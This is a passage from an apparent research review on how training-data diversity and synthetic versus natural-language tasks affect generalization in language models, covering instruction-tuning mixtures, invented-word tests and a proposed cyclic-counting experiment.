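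These results support the practical advice to mix datasets, but they do not replicate the string experiment, because they test a different kind of diversity. In the string experiment, diversity mainly meant the number of different rules. In the coding experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the range of subjects. A collection of 20,000 coding problems already contains far more than 1,000 different instructions, so it was diverse by the first definition from the start. The closest match among the string experiments is the one that restricted the kinds of rules. Its models were tested on rules outside the range they had trained on, whereas HumanEval and MBPP test coding, which made up most of the training data in every mixture.

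Zhang and colleagues built a closer artificial counterpart from algebra, in which the model had to apply given rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. They trained it on some rules with simple expressions and tested it on the same rules with more complicated ones. As they replaced more of the training data with other rules, performance first rose and then fell, as it did with code. This supports the idea that performance depends on balancing practice on the main task with exposure to others, rather than on seeing enough instructions to cross a threshold.

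Keeping the number of examples fixed still rules out an effect of quantity, but natural data brings back other confounds. Replacing a coding problem with an Alpaca request changes the subject and probably the length, difficulty and style of the response. The added examples may also be more relevant to the test, since a general request is closer to an IFEval prompt than a mathematics problem is. That relevance alone might have improved the model, even if the added examples had all been similar to one another.

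OpenOrca and Alpaca were each used to broaden the training data by the same number of examples, but the resulting IFEval scores differed by 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues use plots to show that the datasets cover different areas of meaning, but the plots don't establish how much diversity each one adds. A cleaner test of diversity would take all the examples from one source, keep their length and difficulty similar, and vary only the number of subjects. It would also need a comparison group in which the added examples come from a single unrelated subject.

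*DIVE* (2026) uses generated tasks to train models that use software tools. With the total held at 12,000 examples, extending the tasks from one domain to four improved results on out-of-distribution tests. This helped more than enlarging the dataset, even to 48,000 examples, without widening the range of tools. Adding domains also raises the chance that one of them resembles a test, and that resemblance could explain part of the gain.

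### Testing one hypothesis in both settings

Lake and Baroni made an early attempt to repeat the synthetic failure on "jump" in natural language. They added the invented word "daxy" to English–French training data in a single sentence, "I am daxy", and their network correctly translated only 12.5% of new sentences containing the word. Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test with a different training procedure and got 70.8%. The difficulty of using a word seen in only one context therefore appeared in natural language too, but its size depended heavily on how the researchers trained the network.

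*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT had to use rules given in the prompt, in either natural or synthetic language. The model sometimes did worse with synthetic language, but more often it did better. The paper suggests that unfamiliar language may keep a model from relying on unhelpful associations from earlier training. In the COGS experiment by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, invented words lowered the scores of pretrained models. Replacing natural language with artificial language can evidently remove either useful or misleading knowledge, so researchers can't assume that it always makes a task harder.

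A brief search by name and topic found no study that tests in English what Finlayson and colleagues concluded from regular expressions. Their finding about cyclic counting would be a good one to test first, because `(ab)*` and `(aa)*` have almost identical English versions. The first could be "accept the string if it consists of ab repeated any number of times", and the second could replace "ab" with "aa". A model would get each rule both as a regular expression and in English. If it did worse on `(aa)*` than on `(ab)*` in both forms, the effect would not depend on the notation.

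That experiment would address only the language gap, since people don't ask assistants to check strings of a's and b's. To address the logical gap, researchers would need ordinary tasks that differ in the same way. For example, they could give a model a list of replies to an invitation and ask whether an even number of guests had accepted, or whether at least two had. Both questions use the same list and are about equally long, but only the first requires cyclic counting. Current models might answer both correctly for a short list, so the lists would have to be long enough to produce some errors.
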